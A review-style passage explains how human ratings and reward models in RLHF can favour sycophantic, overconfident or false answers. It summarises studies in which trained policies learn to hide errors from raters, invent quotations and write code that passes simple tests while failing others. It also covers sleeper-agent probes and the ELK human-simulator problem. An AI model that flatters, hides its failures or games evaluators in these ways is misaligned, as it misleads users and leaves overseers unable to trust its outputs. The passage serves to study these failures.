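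Longer answers can also be more useful, so not all of the 121-point advantage is bias. In the data from Hosking and colleagues, quality scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem. Leaderboard visitors may also judge differently from paid crowdworkers, because visitors usually write their own questions and may know something about the subject.

Length and a conversational style can lead people to prefer answers that contain errors. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and others, which found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. People preferred human answers more often, but they still preferred ChatGPT's 39% of the time. Kabir and others attributed the preference for ChatGPT's answers to their wordy, conversational style.

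Wu and Aji propose publishing separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language. Separating the ratings made GPT-4 a better judge of factual accuracy but did little to help crowdworkers, who still gave true and false answers similar ratings. Useful accuracy ratings still depend on raters being able and willing to check the answers.

### Choosing an answer known to be false

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) told people which statements were false so that they would not need to check. The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person made five choices between two prepared ChatGPT responses.

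In the first two experiments, both responses had the same content, but one had its true statements bold and underlined and its false ones grey and crossed out. In the other two, the user had asked about an event too recent for ChatGPT to know. One response acknowledged that ChatGPT might not know the answer, and the other gave a confident false answer. The instructions said that one of the two responses contained false information.

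One experiment of each type ended when participants chose a response. In the other, the unchosen response then disappeared, and participants had to say whether a sentence in their chosen response was true. If they answered wrongly, they had to wait 30 seconds before correcting their answer, so choosing an unmarked or false response could delay them.

| Less truthful option | Chosen when the choice was the whole task | Chosen when a question followed |
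|---|---|---|
| Response without markings | 60.3% (223 of 370) | 51.2% (192 of 375) |
| False answer instead of an admission of ignorance | 69.6% (247 of 355) | 68.3% (273 of 400) |

Raters can prefer unmarked text without preferring falsehood. Many participants commented that the unmarked version looked neater, but that the marked one was more convenient for checking facts. The preference also disappeared when participants had to answer a question about the text.

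The preference for false answers is harder to explain away. In the version with a question, when participants chose a false answer, they judged the sentence correctly afterwards 85% of the time, so inability to judge it apparently explains little of the result. This is the clearest evidence here that people may choose a falsehood when they have been told what it is.

It is much less clear how common that is among ordinary users. The participants had not asked the questions and had no use for the answers. Neither response gave them the correct information, so they lost nothing by choosing the false one. They earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work, and some may have clicked on the response that looked more complete without taking in the instructions.

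The replies to the marked text suggest that participants were not always paying attention. After choosing a marked response, they could see on the screen whether a sentence was true, false or not a factual claim, yet 26% of their first answers were wrong. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues take the success rates as a sign of serious engagement because guessing would have been right only a third of the time, but guessing is a lenient baseline when the formatting shows the answer.

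Participants' stated values also contradict their choices. In the last experiment, they rated the importance of providing only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5 on average, and the importance of providing information even if it is incorrect at 1.25. Yet they chose the false answer in more than two thirds of cases. The researchers compare this to people who say they prefer healthy food but buy junk food. Inattentive clicking would produce the same contradiction, and the two explanations cannot be distinguished from this experiment.

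The breakdown by education in that experiment is also strange. People with a bachelor's degree chose the false answer 76% of the time, compared with 16% for those with a graduate degree and 10% for those with only a high-school education. The last two groups together made only about 50 choices, and the other three experiments showed no such pattern. The third experiment's breakdown by gender lists the 247 choices under the admission of ignorance, which contradicts the abstract and the main results and is probably a labelling mistake.

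The statistical tests treat each participant's five choices as independent, although one person's choices are likely to be similar. In the extreme case, where each participant chose the same way all five times, the preference for false answers would still be statistically significant, but the 60% preference for unmarked text would not. Together, these problems make the 69.6% unsuitable as an estimate of how often users in general would choose an answer they know is false.

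The result still matters for how developers collect feedback. Chatbots sometimes show users two responses and ask which they prefer, without asking why. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues suggest giving more weight to users who have chosen truthful answers before. Developers would then need a trusted record of which answers were true, at least for the questions used to assess users.

### Answers that agree with the user

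People may also favour a false answer because it confirms something they or another user already believe. Sycophancy means winning approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in human comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models.

GPT-4 compared the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as whether they were truthful, polite or in line with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the human choice:

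probability that A is preferred = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)).

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature in people's choices. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs not used to fit it, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response raters preferred, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature moved the chance of winning more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that agreeing with the user raises it from 50% to 56% and being truthful raises it to 55%. When the user is right, one response can do both, and the formula gives it a 61% chance against a response that does neither. When the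 user is wrong, a false answer that agrees with the user beats a truthful one 51% of the time, so there is almost no incentive to be truthful.

These weights do not show why people chose as they did. A rater who shares the user's false belief will choose the agreeable answer while trying to choose the true one. GPT-4 labeled which response was more truthful, so the weight for truthfulness partly reflects GPT-4's mistakes.

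In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used raters who were not the users. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected the misconception with an explanation and one that argued for it. Five people judged each pair, without internet access.

To make the false responses as convincing as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. One false response agreed that the sun looks yellow from space and claimed that it looks white in NASA's photographs only because the cameras have special filters. A reader who doesn't know how those cameras work cannot easily refute this.

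The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, which the researchers defined as those that the model Claude 2 rated more likely to be true. An inability to recognise the truth explains this pattern much better than indifference to it, because people who didn't care about truth would have little reason to choose it more often when the misconception was easier. A persuasive argument misled the crowdworkers more often when they could not recognise the truth.

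The crowdworkers could not look anything up, so the experiment does not show how they would have done with a search engine. It was designed to represent subjects in which raters are not experts and cannot check the claims they read. Sharma and colleagues conclude that non-expert ratings alone may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

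## How ratings become a reward and how training magnifies their errors

Raters who cannot recognise a misconception may choose the false answer only slightly more often than the true one. RLHF converts these choices into scores and trains a policy to score higher, which can turn the raters' slight preference into a strong one in the policy. Two formulas give the strength of the policy's preference.

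### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of raters choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

If the two scores are equal, A is predicted to win 50% of the time. A lead of 1 for A raises that to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where about 174 points equal a lead of 1. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

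Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, give the usual loss for fitting such a model. It is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons, and it is small when the chosen answers are well ahead. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 55 of them choose the false one. If d is the lead of the false answer, the average loss is

−0.55 · ln σ(d) − 0.45 · ln σ(−d).

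The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.55, so d = ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, and the false answer scores 0.20 higher than the true one. The gap would be the same whether all the raters were nearly indifferent or 55 were certain of a misconception and 45 were certain of the truth, because the model represents disagreement between raters as a weak preference.

### From scores to answers

If training did nothing but maximise the score, the policy would always give the false answer, since any lead is enough. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this step. Let π(y) be the policy's probability of giving answer y, and π_ref(y) the reference policy's. Training then maximises

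average of r(y) − β · average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

with both averages taken over the policy's own answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

To find the best policy, define π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

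β · ln Z − β · average of ln(π(y)/π*(y)).

The remaining average is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The optimum is therefore π* itself, usually written as

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose a policy can give one true answer or one false answer, and it gives the true one 60% of the time before training, so the odds of a true answer are 1.5 to 1. The false answer's reward is 0.20 higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(−0.20/0.1), or about 0.135. The odds fall to about 0.2 to 1, which means the policy gives the true answer about 17% of the time. The table gives the results for other cases.

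| Raters choose the true answer | Policy right with β = 0.5 | Policy right with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 50% | 17% |
| 50% of the time | 60% | 60% |
| 55% of the time | 69% | 92% |

The multiplier equals the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, training in effect multiplies by those odds ten times, whether the raters favor true outputs or false ones. If raters choose at chance, their odds are 1 and training leaves the policy unchanged.

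Whether raters slightly favor the true or the false answer on average can therefore matter more than how accurate they are overall. Suppose one panel of raters chooses the true answer 55% of the time on every question. A second panel chooses it 80% of the time on four fifths of the questions, but only 45% of the time on the rest, which concern popular misconceptions. The second panel is more accurate overall, at 73%. Yet with β = 0.1, training on the first panel's ratings produces a policy that is right 92% of the time, while training on the second panel's produces one that is right 83% of the time.

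Both panels raise overall accuracy above the original 60%. With the second panel, though, nearly all the remaining errors concern the misconceptions, where the policy's accuracy fell from 60% to 17%. The same raters are also least able to catch these errors. This pattern is plausible because the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study chose the truthful response less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

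The calculation is simplified. Real prompts have many possible answers, most of which differ in style as well as truth. Training pushes the policy towards the 17% optimum but seldom reaches it. The value of β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

A value of 0.1 is still realistic. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used it in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reinforcement learning step. DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning, and the Bradley–Terry formula fixes the scale of the reward.

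The least realistic simplification is that the reward model reproduces the raters' choice for every pair of answers. In practice, like a discriminator, it relies on features that chosen answers tend to share.

### What reward models reward

Length is one such feature. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the longer answer was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. A reward model that learned only this pattern would give longer answers rewards 0.24 to 0.53 higher. With β = 0.1, that difference would multiply the odds of a longer answer by 11 to about 200. The same research found that the scores of reward models trained on such data correlated strongly with length, even though the imbalance was mild.

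In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for several biases. Four were close to the best available on a standard benchmark, and the fifth was an older model based on the language model DeBERTa. The test questions covered mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and each had a known answer.

One test added a suggested answer to the user's question. The researchers kept only questions where a reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so a wrong choice could not simply reflect missing knowledge. The table shows how often the suggested answer scored highest once the suggestion was added.

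| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%. Even the best model on the first measure scored the user's mistake highest in almost a quarter of cases. In the right-hand column, a correct suggestion should have moved models toward the correct answer, but it moved the Skywork Llama model away from that answer in more than a tenth of cases. Suggestions therefore seem to disturb the scores in ways other than encouraging agreement with the user.

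In a second test, Fein and colleagues compared hedged answers, which began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", with answers that stated the same thing directly. A good reward model should prefer the direct version of a correct answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. All five models significantly preferred the direct version even when the answer was wrong. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the models' accuracy at picking the correct one fell by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores rewards a policy for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

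The researchers also added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the level with the highest score matched how likely the reward model was to be right. The rank correlation (1 for a perfect match in order, 0 for no relationship) was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the DeBERTa model.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length and a longer version of the correct one. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words and the longer correct ones 477. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but picked the correct one much more often when it was longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias, sometimes scoring a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias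 toward length, and apparently overcorrected.

### When style points the wrong way

A benchmark called RM-Bench measures how far style can outweigh substance. It pairs better and worse responses to prompts in chat, programming, mathematics and safety. A language model rewrites each response so that it exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing every style of the better response with every style of the worse one gives nine comparisons, which the benchmark groups into three levels:

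- **Easy:** the better response also has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both responses have the same style.
- **Hard:** the worse response has the more elaborate style.

A judge that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The first row for each model below gives its accuracy without any repair.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
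|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, correction for length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| INF-ORM 70B | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

Wang and colleagues trained the Gemma model, and Shinoda and colleagues tested the other two. The Gemma model did worse than guessing on Hard, so its scores usually followed style when style and substance conflicted. INF-ORM, which has 70 billion parameters and had led another reward-model benchmark, was barely better than guessing on Hard.

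Shinoda and colleagues give an example in which style helps a confident but false answer. A user asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer is short and correct, while the other is longer, uses bold text and several paragraphs, and claims that trees release a special "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the correct one.

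Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.0156 for the false answer predicts that people would choose it 50.4% of the time. With β = 0.1, that lead would reduce a policy's accuracy from 60% to 56%. But many developers now use a reward model to label pairs for DPO. Shinoda and colleagues used one to score five answers to each prompt, then labelled the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. If the two answers about leaves had the highest and lowest scores in such a set, the false one would become the example to imitate, and the label would not record how close the scores were.

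### Repairing the reward model

Some repairs change a finished reward model, and others change its training data. The length correction in the table estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts that variation. It raised FsfairX's accuracy by 30 points on Hard but lowered it by 29 on Easy, which left the model biased in the opposite direction. Accuracy on Normal hardly changed.

Fein and colleagues remove a bias from the reward model's activations. They subtract the average activations for short correct solutions from the average for long ones, which gives a direction p that represents length. They then scale p to a unit vector and replace a new answer's activations h with h − (p·h)p, which has no component along p. The same procedure works for hedging and for the position of an answer in a list. It reduced these biases while lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general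 test of reward models, by less than one percentage point.

The right amount of correction differs between models. Removing the whole confidence component from one Skywork model raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because the component also carried information about how likely the answer was to be right.

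Wang and colleagues instead changed the weight of each pair in the training data. After training the reward model once, they sampled many slightly different versions of its parameters. If the loss on a training pair tended to be high in the versions where the loss on the Hard comparisons was high, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. They estimated this effect for every pair, solved for weights that would trade accuracy on Easy for accuracy on Hard, and retrained the model with them.

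Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The researchers chose the weights using losses on RM-Bench, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, and accuracy there fell by 1.4 points. The new weights also caused a collapse on safety-related prompts that deserve an answer, which the researchers traced to a small group of training pairs. A version with separate targets for each subject gained 10.2 points on Hard and 1.7 overall, but lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2.

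*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that edits only the last layer of a reward model, where a weighted sum of activations becomes the score. The method uses controlled rewrites, such as longer and shorter versions of an answer, to learn how the activations represent attributes including length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user. For each attribute, it then computes an edit that makes the score depend less on that attribute. Given a new set of answers, it applies the edits for the attributes that influence the scores most, without using information about which answers are better.

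Averaged over five reward models, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench Hard from 52.5% to 60.8%. On a test built from public votes between chatbots, limited to cases where style conflicts with people's choices, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, a large gain, but only to about the level of guessing. This test also treats the response voters preferred as correct, though it may not be true.

None of these repairs does much to help a reward model tell true from false. In RM-Bench's Normal setting, both responses have the same style, so accuracy depends mostly on the model's ability to judge substance. Neither repair in the table raised that accuracy. Fein and colleagues tested a length correction on a reward model that chose the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem. The correction removed about nine tenths of the correlation between score and length, but the share of correct choices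 rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Shinoda and colleagues tested truthfulness more directly. In two reward models, they found neurons whose activity followed features such as length, bold text and exclamation marks, and held that activity at its typical value. They then trained two language models on pairs labelled by the reward models with and without this adjustment. The adjustment changed TruthfulQA scores by between −0.3 and +1.0 points.

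A reward model's preference for agreement with the user is harder to remove than its preference for length. Fein and colleagues could not make reward models favour a user's wrong answer less often without also making them favour a correct one less often, or making something else worse. Agreement often goes with a correct answer, so the activations may not distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues report more success, since policies trained with an edited reward model were less sycophantic than policies trained with the original. But Claude Sonnet 5 graded the outputs for sycophancy in general, and the untrained policies already scored low on it. This is an easier test than the factual questions Fein and colleagues used.

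The methods also require someone to identify the bias first. BiasReducer needs a list of attributes, and reweighting needs a benchmark that exposes the problem. Fein and colleagues found a bias that developers are unlikely to list, a weak tendency to reward or penalise text that resembles particular language models' writing.

Even a perfect repair of this kind would not correct the raters' own mistakes. If the raters in the worked example chose the false answer because of what it claimed, a reward model with no style bias should still give that answer a lead of 0.20.

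### Raters who see only part of what happened

More careful raters would not always solve this, because some mistakes come from limits on what raters can see. For example, a user who rates a chatbot's answer usually has not read the web pages the chatbot consulted. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns when the policy has access to the full situation but the rater sees only part of it.

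The rater in this analysis is assumed to be ideal except that they see only an observation o, not the situation s that produced it. The rater assigns a probability B(s|o) to each situation that might have produced o, then averages the situations' true values G(s), weighted by these probabilities. The rater's choices between observations follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these averages as scores. With unlimited data, standard RLHF learns exactly these averages, so the reward for an action is how good its visible result looks to the rater.

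In the simplest example, a rater reads the log of an AI agent installing software. One of the packages is CUDA, which lets programs use a graphics card for calculations. The agent can try to install it and let the log record any error, try to install it but discard error messages, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

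In an invented example, a successful installation is worth 2, skipping it is worth 0, a failure that the log records is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −3 because it leaves the user with a problem they don't know about. Half of all attempts succeed, and the log records every success.

| Agent's behaviour | True average value | Value to a trusting rater | Value to a suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
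| Install and record errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Skip the package | 0 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

The trusting rater thinks a log without CUDA has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, so the log is worth 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3 to them. A recorded failure is worth less, at −1, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors. The suspicious rater puts the chance at 50%, which makes the same log worth −1.5, so the agent learns to record errors. The switch happens when the rater puts the chance at one third, because the log without CUDA is then worth −1, the same as a recorded failure. In small simulations with their own values, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched from hiding errors to recording them where their theory predicted.

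A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. If only a tenth of attempts succeed, installing openly is worth −0.7 on average, so the agent should skip the package. But a rater who is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure gives that log −2.7. The agent then learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to avoid leaving the log silent.

Lang and colleagues describe two failures. In deceptive inflation, a policy raises its apparent value by making the rater overestimate it more. In overjustification, a policy gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. They prove that if the situation fully determines what the rater observes, and no policy that looks best is actually best, then any policy that looks best must show at least one of these failures.

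The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the rater's average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The policy that looks best to the rater has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the policy that is actually best, so this difference is larger for it. The rater must therefore overestimate it more or underestimate it less, on average. This can happen even if the policy has no intent to deceive.

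The result also applies to true and false statements. If a true answer is worth 1 and a false one 0, and the rater either accepts or rejects each answer, average overestimation is the share of all answers that are false but accepted. When a false answer looks the same to the rater as a true one, both get the same score, and the KL formula leaves their relative odds unchanged. When the false answer looks better, training raises its odds relative to the true one. This can happen because its writer was free to invent a more convincing detail than the facts provided.

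Lang and colleagues show that developers who know raters' beliefs exactly can sometimes correct for what the raters cannot see, but that the raters' choices may still fit several different sets of values. In the software example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. Choices based on the log reveal only an average value for the two cases, so they are compatible with a very high value for success with errors discarded, and a policy trained on that value would hide its errors.

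In four small tests, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. They also acknowledge that nobody can fully write down a person's beliefs about a complicated situation.

### Predicting the rater instead of reporting the truth

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) raises a related worry about a model that learns from correct labels. It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system protects a diamond. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted video, and the system chooses actions whose video looks good to them.

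Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so people watching the video would still see a safe diamond. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The researchers therefore propose adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on cases simple enough for them to know the answer.

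Two different reporters would do well in that training. The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Where people's beliefs are correct, both give the same answers and have the same loss, so training does not favour either. They differ only where people would be fooled, which are the cases the reporter is meant to handle.

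The direct translator and the human simulator fit correct labels equally well, but mistakes in the labels favor the simulator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training cases, the direct translator matches 9,900 labels and the human simulator matches all 10,000. Training to reduce the loss then rewards the simulator for copying the mistakes.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the argument to a language model that answers questions. Even if the people who train the model never make a mistake, training rewards it equally for telling the truth and for telling them what they think is true. The same ambiguity affects probes fitted to labelled statements. A probe that detects what people believe would give the same results as one that detects truth on every statement that people label correctly.

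A reward model is trained to predict what raters will choose, so it resembles a human simulator by design. Fein and colleagues' suggestion test is consistent with this, because the reward models scored the correct answer highest until a user suggested a wrong one, and raters are known to favour agreement. But the test cannot show that the models were predicting raters' beliefs, and a general sensitivity to the prompt's wording could produce some of the same errors.

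Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works in every case they can imagine, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. They do not claim that training would usually produce a human simulator. They also find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already modeled the situation and the reporter would only have to translate. But translating from an unfamiliar representation of the world could be harder than imitating a person.

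Adding more cameras would make people harder to fool. The researchers think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because a capable enough system might find actions that deceive all the cameras. Another idea is to change the training so that it favours the direct translator. A human simulator's answers depend only on what people can see, so one proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a dishonest reporter could also earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video, then answering as if that situation were real.

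## Whether training on ratings makes models more truthful or more misleading

RLHF reinforces whatever gets high ratings, so it can make a model more or less truthful, depending on how well the ratings match the truth. To find out which happens, researchers compare a model before and after training. They need to measure how easily people can spot the model's errors as well as how many it makes, because a model that makes slightly fewer errors could still leave its users worse off if the remaining ones are much harder to spot.

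Early evidence suggested that training on ratings makes models more truthful. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that their InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, the model they had started from. On tasks such as summarising, the new models invented information about half as often. But the models were also trained on answers that people had written, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the ratings. They also don't show how many of the remaining errors a reader would notice.

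### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues measured both the model's errors and people's ability to catch them. One of their two tasks used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answer to each question. The researchers kept that answer and the most popular wrong one, and the policy had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The other task was their programming experiment, which used problems from the APPS benchmark.

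The policies started from models with about 7 billion parameters, which first learned to imitate example answers or programs. The researchers then trained them with one of three rewards:

1. A task-specific reward model for question answering, which had learned from people's verdicts on 8,525 answers with arguments.
2. A general reward model, also used for question answering, which had learned from 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena.
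3. For programming, the proxy reward for passing the two simplest tests.

Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing website, to judge the question-answering outputs. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Each evaluator saw the question, the passage, the two options and the policy's answer, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. The researchers had started with 45 people for question answering and 20 for programming, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model.

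The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one.

The table gives the results before and after RLHF for 250 questions or problems per setting.

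| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of all verdicts that were wrong | Rise in acceptance of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

People approved more outputs, although correctness barely changed in any of the settings. The abstract by Wen and colleagues reports that false acceptance rose by 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points, and the relative increases were between 50% and 62%. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

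The false acceptance figures cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. The sampling method implies about 100 such questions in each setting. If each output received one verdict, the margin of error on each increase would be about 13 points either way. The increases are therefore probably real, but their size is uncertain.

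Most evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. A test of whether the average evaluator got worse gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049 respectively. The programming value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05 because there were only ten evaluators. Evaluators did not put in less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes for answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540).

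The evaluators had only three minutes, though, and a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read. They could only search it for the relevant part or check the quotations in the argument. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the same outputs would mislead someone who had read the whole passage.

### How the wrong outputs became more convincing

The question-answering policy invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and some arguments began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the evidence looked better. On a question about open access (making research papers free to read), the RLHF-trained policy supported its wrong answer with invented quotations about the billions that open access would add to national economies,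 and an evaluator agreed with the answer because of the statistics.

Checking quotations against the passage would expose invented evidence, but not real quotations taken out of context. In a question about a science-fiction story, both versions of the model quoted real fragments to support the wrong option. The evaluator saw that the earlier version's quotation did not support its answer, but accepted the trained version's.

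The programs changed in a similar way. In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The earlier program looked at the banknotes of the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and the evaluator found this mistake by reading the code. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious flaw and passed all five tests that the evaluator wrote.

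Incorrect programs also became harder to read. They contained fewer helper functions, which split a program into named parts, and had more complicated branching. Evaluators then had to rely on their own tests, which resembled the simple ones that the reward was based on. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the benchmark. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the evaluator could find its error because the code was clearly structured.

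Wen and colleagues also trained policies with actual correctness as the reward and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and false acceptance increased much less than with the flawed rewards. In question answering, the reward no longer depended on the policy's arguments, which remained unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. This comparison suggests that the flaws in the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the increase in false acceptance.

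### A probe that found nothing

A reliable probe could have warned the evaluators. Wen and colleagues tried a method that other researchers had developed on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. The method records a model's activations when it answers "yes" and when it answers "no" to whether it is a helpful AI. It subtracts one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then scores a new output by where its activations fall along that direction. On sleeper agents, these scores separated flawed programs from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

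Wen and colleagues replaced the simple direction with a small neural network and searched over layers and training settings for the best result. Even the best version did little better than guessing on the outputs of their own policy. Choosing the best of many settings normally makes a method look better than it is, so this failure is more convincing.

A probe for deception may have more to detect in a sleeper agent than in the RLHF policy. A sleeper agent has two modes of behaviour and a trigger that switches between them, and the switch may be easy to see in the activations. The RLHF policy had no trigger. Its training rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, and it could learn to write them without representing that they would fail the other tests. A probe would then have nothing to find, even though the programs misled people.

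### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the experiment represents ordinary RLHF. When they reran the code, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The model released with the code, trained only on examples, already chose B 88.5% of the time.

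The code showed a possible reason. Neither of the reward models for question answering received the story. Each scored an answer using only the question, the options and the policy's argument, so it could not check a quotation or work out which option was correct. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of the story, about a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as having too little information to settle the question.

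A policy in this position has little opportunity to learn which answers are right, but it can still learn which arguments score well. It may have had some ability to learn right answers, because correctness rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly. If the stories were just as short in that run, the policy may have picked up patterns in how correct options are worded.

Chandna and colleagues then tried to fix the experiment for the general reward model by giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could take longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also told the policy to reason before it answered, and revised the instructions to the reward model. The table compares the results with two runs that lacked the full story.

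| Version of the experiment | Full story | Model | Accuracy during RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, rerun | No | Llama 2 | Fell slightly while reward rose |
| Repaired | Yes | Llama 3.1 | Rose from 49% to 72% |
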